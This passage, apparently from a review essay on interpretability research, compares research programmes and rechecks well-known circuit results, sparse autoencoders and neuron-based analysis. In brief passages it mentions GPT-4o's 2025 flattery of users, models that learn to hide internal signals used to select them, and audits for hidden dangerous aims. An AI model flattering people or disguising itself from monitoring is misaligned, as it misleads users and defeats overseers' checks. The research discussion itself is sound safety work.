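Other sceptics say that AI is engineering and needs results more than theories. Potts compares them to structural engineers who see no need for models of wind, and lists cases where analysis improved AI models. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used their visualisation method to find a better image classifier, and the discovery of induction heads later helped researchers design better state space models, an alternative to transformers.

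Potts found it hardest to answer the objection that interpretability was not making AI safer. In 2025 GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the post-training and system prompt. As far as the public knew, nobody used a circuit or a particular set of activations to find or fix it. Potts wrote that someone whose livelihood depended on judging a model's risk would be sensible to rely on adversarial behavioural testing for now, and to invest in interpretability for when those tests began to fail. Potts was writing in August 2025, before Anthropic's researchers used steering in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Lindsey's concerns about models' written reasoning suggest that one kind of behavioural evidence is already getting weaker.

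### Where the programmes collide

| | Ambitious | Pragmatic | Trained explainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Understand fully how networks work | Solve problems that matter for the safety of future AI | Answer people's questions about what a model is doing |
| Object studied | Mostly small or specially trained models | Recent large models and models with planted faults | Activations from models of any size |
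| Typical method | Find features and circuits, then test them by replacement | The simplest method that works, inside or outside the network | Train a second model to describe activations or predict from them |
| Success | The explanation can replace the real computation without loss of performance | Progress on a proxy task | Answers that prove true when people check them |
| Failure | Strict scores stay at zero, or explanations become as complicated as the network | A method without internals does as well, or success does not carry over to the real goal | Inventions that users cannot detect |

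The entries on failure are inferred from each programme's aims, since none of the three has said when it would give up. Feyerabend objected to Lakatos that, without a time limit, supporters can always say success is still to come, and the same objection applies here. Google DeepMind has a time limit for explorations but none for the programme. A commenter who supports Gao suggested that "promising" should mean an approach could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour, which would at least give critics a date to judge it by.

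The sharpest exchange under Gao's post was about what full understanding could mean. One commenter considered three possibilities. The first is that a person could answer any question about the network, which seems impossible because a network contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Gao might instead ask only that a person could answer any particular question, given enough time. But to be certain of an answer, the person would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network contradicts it, which again means accounting for all the detail. The third possibility is to accept strong but incomplete evidence, and the commenter asked why anyone should still call this ambitious interpretability. The commenter liked most of the research Gao described and objected mainly to aiming at something probably impossible.

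This criticism succeeds against the word "fully", but there are many degrees of understanding between a complete account and a single successful steering vector. Another commenter, with a background in algebra, asked whether researchers might explain every small region of the data well and still have no good explanation for the whole network. Such a collection of local explanations would fall short of Gao's goal but far exceed what any pragmatic project needs.

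Gao's supporters also argued that if developers use a signal from inside a model to decide which models to keep, they favour models that hide the signal. This argument does not depend on full understanding, and it limits how much developers can rely on any partial method. Someone who understands the cause of a fault could correct the fault itself, and the deeper evidence might be harder for the model to disguise. No one has yet shown that ambitious methods would resist disguise better, but testing a method only on models that have not been under pressure to evade it is a real weakness.

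Commenters on Google DeepMind's post argued about how discoveries happen. A critic asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. The critic also wanted methods that, if successful, would let people know in advance that a system was safe. A defender replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, which can greatly reduce the risk even if nobody can be sure in advance. Nanda's team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity but thinks too many already do, though it admits this is hard to measure.

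yogesh attacks the pragmatic programme from the other side. Interpretability research has two scoreboards, one for understanding and one for improving some measured outcome. Pragmatic researchers take on the extra cost of working with internals, but their competitors are people who use prompting and have no such cost. The projects that survive are those that improve the number, whatever they teach. yogesh thinks natural language autoencoders may fail on both counts, because users can't trace an explanation to its source and the explanation may be false. The advice is to commit to one scoreboard or the other.

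The advice goes too far. Venhoff and Arcuschin's hybrid model did well on a task because they had understood something, so the two scores can rise together. Researchers who start with prompting, as Google DeepMind recommends, take on the extra work only when prompting fails. yogesh's point about incentives is stronger. A result that explains a model but improves no metric is harder to defend under the pragmatic standard, even if it later proves as useful as Geva's.

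### One role or several?

The programmes usually answer different questions. An auditor may need to know this week why a model took a forbidden action. A researcher designing a safety method for the next generation of models wants to know why the method works, and a theorist may want to know why networks learn what they do. A short experiment with prompts could answer the auditor's question but be useless to the theorist. Google DeepMind nevertheless wants to judge ambitious work by its results on tasks, and Gao wants researchers to value rigour much more. A benchmark with a single passing score would therefore favour one programme over another while appearing to measure quality.

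The programmes do compete on one task, assuring people that a model has no dangerous hidden aim. Pragmatic methods and trained explainers can find such an aim, but failing to find one does little to show that none exists. A complete account of the model could rule out such an aim, if people could produce and check that account. Orgad and colleagues note that regulators would need credible claims that dangerous mechanisms are absent, and that how to provide them is largely unsolved even for models with public weights.

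## Do the field's model results hold up?

Barez and colleagues name three results from 2022 and 2023 in their account of how circuit research spread to language models: induction heads, a circuit that chooses between two names, and modular arithmetic in toy networks. Researchers have had several years to recheck them. The results have mostly held up as descriptions of what the networks contain, but less well as explanations of how the networks compute or what their parts are for.

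### Addition on a circle

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, where 8 + 6 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

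Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network places each number on a circle and adds by rotating. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 sits at 240° and 6 at 180°. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine:

8 → (cos 240°, sin 240°) = (−1/2, −√3/2)

6 → (cos 180°, sin 180°) = (−1, 0)

Two trigonometric identities then give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y = (−1/2)(−1) − (−√3/2)(0) = 1/2

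sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y = (−√3/2)(−1) + (−1/2)(0) = √3/2

The point (1/2, √3/2) lies at 60°, which is 2 o'clock. To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate c by cos(60° − 30°c), which is largest when c is 2.

With one circle, the right answer barely wins. Candidates 1 and 3 score 0.87 against its 1, and with 113 numbers the runner-up would trail by only about 0.0015. The network therefore uses several circles, with a different step size on each. Suppose the clock had a second circle with steps of 150°:

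| Candidate's distance from the right answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on first circle | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| Score on second circle | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The right answer now leads by 1 instead of 0.13. The main network in the study used five circles.

A weighted sum of these cosine scores accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output. When the researchers removed the frequency of any one of the five circles from the output, the network's error rose sharply. When they removed everything except those five frequencies, the error fell by 70%. The explanation also led to a new finding about grokking. By tracking the five frequencies through training, the researchers found that the rotation method had formed well before accuracy jumped, and that the jump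 came as the network discarded its memorised answers.

### The clock and the pizza

A small change in the network's design seemed to produce a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the rotation method the Clock and then studied a transformer whose attention they held constant. That transformer still put the numbers on circles, but it appeared to average the two numbers' points instead of adding their angles.

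The midpoint between 8 and 6 on the clock face is (−0.75, −0.43), which lies on the line through 1 and 7. The midpoints of all other pairs that add up to 2 on the clock, such as 0 and 2 or 5 and 9, lie on the same line. The network can therefore compute the answer by finding the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around these lines look like slices, so Zhong and colleagues called the method the Pizza.

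The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. The numbers 4 and 10 also add up to 2, but they sit opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the clock. The numbers 5 and 11 have the same midpoint, although they add up to 4. A network using the Pizza method should therefore give less confident answers when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the constant-attention network. On each of its three main circles, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in output and the Clock formula for about 75%.

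Networks switched abruptly from the Pizza algorithm to the Clock algorithm as the strength of attention increased. Many networks fitted neither description. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones, arranged the numbers in clean circles. If networks trained on the same simple sums could end up with different algorithms, an explanation of one network might be of little help in understanding another.

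Two papers from 2025 argue that the difference was superficial. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) describe one strategy behind both methods. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the one that appears in every set. The Chinese remainder theorem is an exact version of this idea. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 is 10. The networks use an approximate version, in which each set contains numbers that are near each other on one of the circles. The theory implies that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the trained networks fitted that prediction closely.

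Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues then reexamined a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong's team had published, in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025). When they analysed all the first-layer neurons for one circle together, both networks showed the same disc of averaged points. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two designs gave nearly the same result. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

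The findings of circles and a small set of frequencies have held up. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement a robust regularity across studies, though it is not universal, since Zhong found some non-circular networks. The account of how a network combines its two inputs has changed twice. Outside researchers need to check the second change, because everyone who wrote the first 2025 paper also worked on the second paper. In 2023, removing frequencies could not have distinguished the Clock from the Pizza, because both would fail without the circles.

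### Three explanations of group multiplication

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the rotation idea to other kinds of combination in *A Toy Model of Universality*. Five objects can be reordered in 120 ways, and any two reorderings done in succession are equivalent to a single one. They trained a small network to predict that single reordering from the two. Mathematicians can represent each reordering by a matrix, so that the product of two matrices represents the combined reordering. Rotations can be represented and combined in the same way, which makes modular addition a special case.

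Chughtai and colleagues argued that the network looks up a matrix for each of its two inputs, multiplies the matrices and compares the product with every possible answer. They supported this with four kinds of evidence, mostly modelled on Nanda's. The theory predicts two patterns in the network's output, and these accounted for 84.8% of the output's variation.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used the same design on the same task and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where each matrix is a single number. In the paper's account, most neurons test a simple property of the combined reordering, such as whether it moves a particular object to a particular place. For five objects, 25 such tests are enough to identify any reordering.

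They thought most of the earlier evidence was a by-product of these tests. A network that counts how many properties a candidate shares with the right answer will produce output that correlates with the matrix formula, even if it never multiplies matrices. They could not reproduce the rest. Their account also implied that ReLU was limiting the network's accuracy, because it discards negative sums that the tests could use. When they replaced ReLU with a function that keeps the size of negative sums, the average loss, a measure of error, fell from about 2 in a million to less than 1 in a trillion.

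In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, however, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found gaps in both accounts. Each team had described individual neurons correctly without fully explaining how the neurons work together. Wu and colleagues proposed a mechanism that produces both patterns and explains why networks learn one type of matrix more often than another of the same size. A complete mechanism needs at least 25 neurons for the first type and 100 for the second.

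Wu and colleagues tested explanations by turning them into proofs. Someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy without trying all 14,400 pairs of inputs. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in about a third of the time an exhaustive check took. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half, and they claim to understand only about half of the networks they examined. The explanation from Stander's team gave no useful guarantee for any of the networks, though Wu and colleagues say they may have translated it into a proof too pessimistically.

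Wu and colleagues also repeated the earlier team's interventions on a network where they knew that team's explanation was wrong, and got results in the same direction as the earlier team's. So although an intervention can show that an explanation is wrong, passing one is weaker evidence that the explanation is right.

The observations about neurons held up throughout, but the proposed algorithm changed each time. Researchers disagreed even though these networks have only one hidden layer and mathematicians completely understand the task, which is a reason for caution when working on language models. Some researchers now rely less on inspection. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), for example, derives from first principles the order in which such networks learn their features, and extends the task from pairs to longer sequences.

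### Induction heads

In the induction circuit, one attention head marks each token with the token before it, and another uses those marks to continue repeated text. Researchers have since mostly questioned how much else this mechanism explains.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Catherine Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, meaning a model's tendency to predict text better as it reads more of it. Induction heads appeared at the same point in training as a sudden improvement in this ability. The researchers had strong causal evidence for small models with only attention layers, but their evidence for larger models was correlational. They called the overall case preliminary and indirect.

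"In-context learning" can also mean picking up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, and induction heads seem to matter less for this ability. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt studied 12 language models, comparing induction heads with "function vector" heads, which encode the task that the examples demonstrate. Performance depended mainly on the function vector heads, especially in larger models. Many of these heads started out as induction heads during training, so induction may be a step towards the function vector mechanism.

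In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that some induction heads in GPT-2 small helped to signal that a name had already appeared, which is a different job from the one that made these heads famous. The two-step mechanism of induction heads is probably the safest result here to put in a textbook, and Barez and colleagues use them as their case study in three chapters. The claim that induction heads explain most in-context learning needs its original caveats and should specify the kind of learning.

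### The indirect-object circuit

A model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences like this, and it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. They then used patching to trace the circuit backwards from the output.

Their explanation involves 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others use this information to make the "name mover" heads attend less to "John", and the name movers then copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

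Other heads were harder to explain. A few make the right answer less likely, perhaps to limit the penalty for confident mistakes. "Backup" name movers normally do little but take over when researchers disable the regular ones. The circuit also left out the model's neuron layers, although GPT-2 small could not do the task when the researchers removed all but the first. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit failed the hardest of their tests.

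Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) later questioned the score as well. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, they pointed out that Wang and colleagues defined their circuit by the connections between parts of the model but tested it by replacing the output of whole parts. They found that a circuit's faithfulness score is highly sensitive to choices like this one.

The size of the circuit is just as hard to pin down. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares an ordinary model with one trained to resist adversarial inputs. For the same name task, it gives the number of connections that a circuit needs to reach each level of faithfulness:

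| Faithfulness required | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Adversarially trained model | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The ordinary model seems to have the simpler circuit at 70%, but at 95% its circuit is eight times larger than the other model's. The paper reasonably treats anything below 85% as too incomplete to count as a circuit, but even between 85% and 95% the ordinary model's circuit grows sixteenfold.

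Researchers still describe the task in terms of name movers and the heads that direct them, so the broad description of the circuit has lasted. But exactly which components belong to it now seems to depend on how Wang and colleagues chose to measure it.

### Much smaller circuits in sparse models

One response to the tangled circuits in ordinary models is to train models with simpler ones. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained so that most of their weights are zero. The researchers then removed every part of a model that a simple task did not need. The remaining circuits were, on average, about 16 times smaller than circuits found the same way in ordinary models that predict text about equally well. When the researchers instead removed only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed, so the rest of the network could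 not take over as GPT-2's backup heads do.

Leo Gao, who worked on these models, makes a more dramatic comparison in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. The circuit in GPT-2 contains more than two dozen heads with 64 channels each, while the sparse models handle behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao's team also used a stricter test, replacing the activations outside the circuit with averages from all the training text. Wang and colleagues had used averages from sentences much like those in the task, which preserve a lot of useful information.

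The 16-fold figure is fairer because both sides of the comparison use the same tasks and pruning method. Even so, OpenAI trained these models to be sparse, so their tidy circuits do not show that GPT-2 contains equally tidy ones that Wang and colleagues missed. Gao acknowledges this but guesses that the approach could be extended to existing models. One possible way is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations.

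Another limitation is that the researchers selected the clean circuits. Gao says that neurons and connections picked at random from the sparse models are generally much harder to interpret. But *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

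### Do researchers copy these results?

Researchers have modeled new work on the solution to modular addition, much as Kuhn thought scientists do with exemplars. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) applies Nanda's analysis to image generators that add numbers using pictures, and finds the same trigonometric identities. *Assign and Add* (2026) examines a network that learned a larger arithmetic task, and finds a neuron that almost perfectly matches a pattern Andrey Gromov had worked out for modular addition alone.

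The original solution has also left puzzles for others to solve, as Kuhn expected of a good exemplar. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) calls the task "a canonical problem" and studies how the neurons' separate contributions combine and why training settles on particular frequencies. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) shows which parts of the theory still hold when matrices replace simple rotations.

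Copying an exemplar can also spread its mistakes. Chughtai and colleagues had good reason to treat reorderings like rotations, and they were right that the neurons reflect the matrices. But they carried over the exemplar's idea that the network multiplies its inputs together, and later researchers questioned that idea in both tasks. Bernoulli took less risk when he treated water like a pendulum, because he could compare the speed he predicted with the speed of real water. Chughtai's theory predicted the network's output well but still seems to have been wrong about how the network produced it.

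Researchers often borrow the task and model from the indirect-object circuit work without copying its solution. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), for instance, uses the task to study what happens inside GPT-2 small when it gives the wrong name. The task was chosen partly because its answers are easy to score and partly because there are earlier findings to compare with.

The circuit is now so well known that a language model can reproduce a description of it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints a GPT-5 response that explains the main groups of heads, lists the "canonical" ones and wrongly credits the work to Anthropic. Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. This makes the circuit a poor test of whether an AI system can do interpretability research, because the system might reproduce a memorized answer instead of discovering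 it.

The results can still be exemplars in Kuhn's sense despite these revisions. But the revisions show that the field lacks one of the signs of maturity listed earlier, which is that separate teams studying the same case reach the same conclusion.

The more serious gap is that there is no comparable result for a frontier model. Gao says that the sparse-model approach cannot scale that far, and that Anthropic's circuit tracing, which can, gives up some rigour to do so. The Claude experiment that replaced "spider" with "ant" established one intermediate step, but did not explain how the model gets from spinning webs to "spider", or from "spider" to eight legs. The features that researchers have extracted from large models are a catalogue of possible parts, and do not explain how those parts produce a behaviour. Students who want a worked example that follows a behaviour from input to output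 still have to use GPT-2 small or networks that do little except arithmetic.

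## Is there an agreed unit of analysis?

To explain how a frontier model gets from "webs" to "spider", researchers have to identify which of its parts are responsible, and they disagree about what the parts are. In 2026, different groups were studying sparse autoencoder features, pieces of the weights, single neurons, and directions that correspond to words.

The disagreement makes findings hard to combine. Chemists had the same trouble before the Karlsruhe congress of 1860 because they used different atomic weights and so wrote different formulas for the same substance. August Kekulé's textbook of 1861 listed 19 formulas that chemists had used for acetic acid. If one interpretability team explains a behaviour with 40 neurons and another explains it with 12 dictionary features, both could be right, but nobody can tell without a way to translate one list into the other.

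Well-chosen parts also make a mechanism shorter to describe. Someone could cut a car engine into one-centimetre cubes and record how each cube pushes on its neighbours, but the record would be enormous and would not identify parts such as pistons.

### What sparse autoencoders optimise

A sparse autoencoder has a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, each of length 1. For an activation x, it gives every direction a strength f of zero or more, and adds up the results:

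x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant. In the standard version, training looks for the directions and strengths that minimise

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, which keeps the sum close to the real activation. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the directions and so pushes the autoencoder to explain each activation with only a few of them. Without the penalty, a dictionary with more directions than the network has neurons could rebuild the same activation in infinitely many ways. The number λ sets how much reconstruction error is traded for using fewer directions.

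The penalty made early autoencoders underestimate the strength of directions, an error called shrinkage. If a direction's true strength is 1, the autoencoder's estimate f minimises (1 − f)² + λf, which gives f = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the estimate is 0.9. Later designs avoid this, for instance by limiting how many directions can be active instead of penalising their strength.

Neither term in the objective depends on what the network does with the activation afterwards. Researchers hope the shortest description is also the one the network uses, but the objective does not guarantee it.

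### Features that split, vanish or change

In 2023 Anthropic researchers trained dictionaries of several sizes on a one-layer language model. A dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 had three: one for the letters, one for the digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. The network was the same both times, so the number of base64 features depended on the dictionary size the researchers chose. This effect, called feature splitting, may be harmless, as a map can show a country or its counties.

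Absorption is more troublesome. Suppose a network uses direction s for words that start with S, and direction w, at right angles to it, for the word "short". The activation on "snake" is s and the activation on "short" is s + w. Two different dictionaries can rebuild both perfectly:

| Dictionary | Active on "snake" | Total strength | Active on "short" | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s and w | s | 1 | s and w | 2 |
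| s and (s + w)/√2 | s | 1 | (s + w)/√2 | 1.41 |

The second dictionary has the lower penalty, so training favors it. Its first feature still looks like a detector for words that start with S, but it doesn't activate on "short". David Chanin and colleagues found this pattern in 2024, when they tested whether autoencoders on language models had learned features for first letters. One apparent S detector missed "short", and a feature for that word activated instead. They confirmed the problem in hundreds of autoencoders, and changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary was not enough to remove it. An auditor who relied on a feature for deception could miss some cases in the same way.

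The features also depend on the random numbers that training starts from, which a "seed" determines. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, using the same data but different seeds. Only 30% of the features were shared. The rest could all be real, if the network has far more features than any dictionary can hold. Paulo and Belrose concluded that people should treat a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

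Thomas Heap and colleagues tried a stricter control the same year. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models of up to about 7 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. A language model then wrote a label for each feature, and the labels predicted when the features would activate about equally well for trained and random networks. A random network has learned nothing, but the words in its input are already structured, and some of that structure survives in its activations. So a feature with an accurate label may reflect the text rather than anything the network learned. Readable labels are therefore poor evidence for the features of trained networks, though the result does not show that those features are false.

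The dictionaries are also incomplete. Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in a forum post that when researchers replace one layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction, the model usually predicts text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying circuits of features means doing this at several layers at once, which could make predictions even worse. Many papers report the loss on a linear scale, which makes the damage look smaller than it is. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because reducing the loss takes much more computing power when it is already low.

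Barez and colleagues list splitting, absorption and instability across seeds among the known failures of sparse autoencoders, along with duplicate features and "dead" ones that never activate. Sharkey used several of these failures to argue that it was time to try another unit of analysis.

### Dividing the weights

The network that stored three colours in two neurons shows how parameter decomposition works. It has six weights, two for each colour. One could write them as a sum of three components, where the red component contains the two red weights and zeros everywhere else, and likewise for green and blue. This division meets the method's three requirements:

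- It is *faithful*, because the components add up to the original weights.
- It is *minimal*, because each input needs as few components as possible. If only red is present, someone could delete the green and blue components without changing the output.
- It is *simple*, because each component does one small job. Here each one reads a single colour and writes a single direction.

In a real network nobody knows the components beforehand, so researchers have to train them. Sharkey's team published a first version in January 2025. It recovered the right components in small networks with known answers, including one that stored five features in two dimensions, but it needed a lot of computing power and careful tuning. A version that needs less computing power followed in June. It cuts each layer's weights into simple pieces and trains a helper network to estimate which pieces matter for a given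 input. It then removes the others by random amounts to check that the output stays the same.

The faithfulness requirement should prevent one kind of splitting. If a single mechanism handles both the letters and the digits in base64, a dictionary can add a separate direction for each, but a decomposition cannot include a full copy of the mechanism for each, because two copies would add up to twice the original weights.

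The method may not prevent absorption. Minimality favors using one component instead of two, much as the sparsity penalty does, so a component for "short" might still take over part of the S detector's function. Faithfulness would block this only where the network applies the same weights to all words starting with S. Faithfulness also doesn't determine how to divide the weights, since many sets of components add up to the same total, just as 12 is both 7 + 5 and 8 + 4. The choice among them depends on the other two requirements, and researchers decide how much each requirement counts.

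The method has been slow to reach large models. In November 2025 Casper Christensen and Logan Riggs Smith extended it to transformers. They recovered the two-step induction circuit from a toy model and found components for concepts such as golf and basketball in GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million weights. Finding a few components is well short of decomposing the whole model. Researchers studying neurons were working on models hundreds of times larger within a year.

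### Neurons again

Neurons have a practical advantage over both alternatives because researchers can find them without training a second system. The network's design also distinguishes neurons from arbitrary directions, because it applies functions such as ReLU to each neuron separately.

In November 2025, Aryaman Arora and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce revived the case for using neurons as the unit of analysis. They found that circuits made of neurons could be about as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features. Around 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. In another task, the model had to identify a city's state and then that state's capital. Small groups of neurons handled individual steps, such as finding the state, and steering those groups changed the answer.

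Cammarata's essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, made a much broader claim in October 2026. It was partly a retraction, since Cammarata had worked on the early examples that convinced people neurons were tangled. The best known was the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review report, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

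The other famous example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across several dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah had interpreted this as the network storing "car" in a spare combination of neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later layer reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit like it.

Cammarata attributes the confusing neurons in InceptionV1 to flaws in the network's design that later designs corrected. When the network is given those corrections but keeps the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret, up from almost none. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had neurons for broader categories, such as a single neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car.

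This resembles feature splitting, which happens when a dictionary grows while the network being studied stays the same. But here the network itself grew, so the finer categories belong to it.

For language models, the evidence is more preliminary. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". In Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Estimates from 2023 were far lower. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

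The new figures depend on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this spread to related text *recursive generalization*. The connection is convincing to someone who has watched the neuron develop, but a person with enough imagination can connect almost any two topics. The V shape has the same weakness, because people proposed it after seeing the cats and cars. A fair test would mix real pairs of meanings with random ones and ask raters whether each pair is related, without telling them which pairs are real.

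Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns against taking its percentages too precisely. MIT Technology Review also quoted several sceptics, as *Media Monitor* recounts. Christopher Potts thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much.

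### Measuring the neuron claim

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

The rise in loss is not negligible. A rough rule from 2020 holds that loss is inversely proportional to computing power raised to the power of 0.05. By that rule, the same rise would be expected from training with a little over half the computing power. A rule like the one Bushnaq used would equate it to a larger cut in computing power. The rise still seems small compared with the damage from inserting an autoencoder, although the two tests alter a model in different ways.

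Tigges and colleagues next had AI agents describe what neurons do, and tested the descriptions in three ways. First, a second model used them to judge whether a neuron would fire on a passage. It was right 95% of the time, but the comparison passages were random text, and near misses would have been harder. Second, the researchers switched neurons off and replaced the missing activations with ones predicted from the descriptions. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. Third, the descriptions could be used to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

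They found that most neurons have one role, or one that matters far more than the others, but they concede that some are genuinely polysemantic. They define a role by a neuron's connections, so two unrelated kinds of text can belong to the same role if the network processes them the same way.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) similarly looks at what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for a question about a password cracker and for another about the author of a Gospel. The inputs have little in common, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so single neurons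 are rarely whole mechanisms, even when they are interpretable.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked Goodfire's sparsity result on 23 open models, keeping the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss. The picture changed with size:

| Gemma 3 model | Share of neurons needed per token | Number needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest (270 million weights) | 37.9% | about 14,000 |
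| Largest (27 billion weights) | 21.5% | about 286,000 |

The larger model needs a smaller share of its neurons, but it has 36 times as many, so it needs about 20 times as many in total. The number needed rose in all four families of ordinary, non-expert models that inneratom-ai tested, though by only 1.4 times in one of them. Goodfire's figure also depended on leaving out a group of neurons that processes every token. With that group included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, up from 7.8%.

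Sparsity is a matter of degree. Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma had one clear label, a full account of a single token would involve 286,000 neurons, and researchers would still need units larger than neurons to understand it. This supports Hilton's objection more than Cammarata's optimism. It doesn't show that the labels are wrong, and inneratom-ai plans to test them separately.

Outside checks matter because the claim has commercial consequences. OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, and Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises the research but notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to those companies' models, whose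 designs are secret.

### Words the model is ready to use

The Jacobian lens starts from the words a model can produce. Suppose someone nudges an activation in a middle layer. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and slightly changes the scores of possible words, both at the current position and later in the text. A Jacobian is a table of these effects: how much each number at the end changes for a small change in each number in the middle. For layer ℓ, the lens takes the average

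J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final/∂h_ℓ

where h_ℓ is an activation at that layer and h_final is an activation at the last layer. The average covers 1,000 prompts and many positions in each. An effect that occurs in only one context mostly disappears, which leaves a general tendency to say the word. Multiplying J_ℓ by the model's final table of word scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. An older method, the logit lens, skips J_ℓ and assumes that directions mean the same thing in every layer, so it works poorly in the earlier ones.

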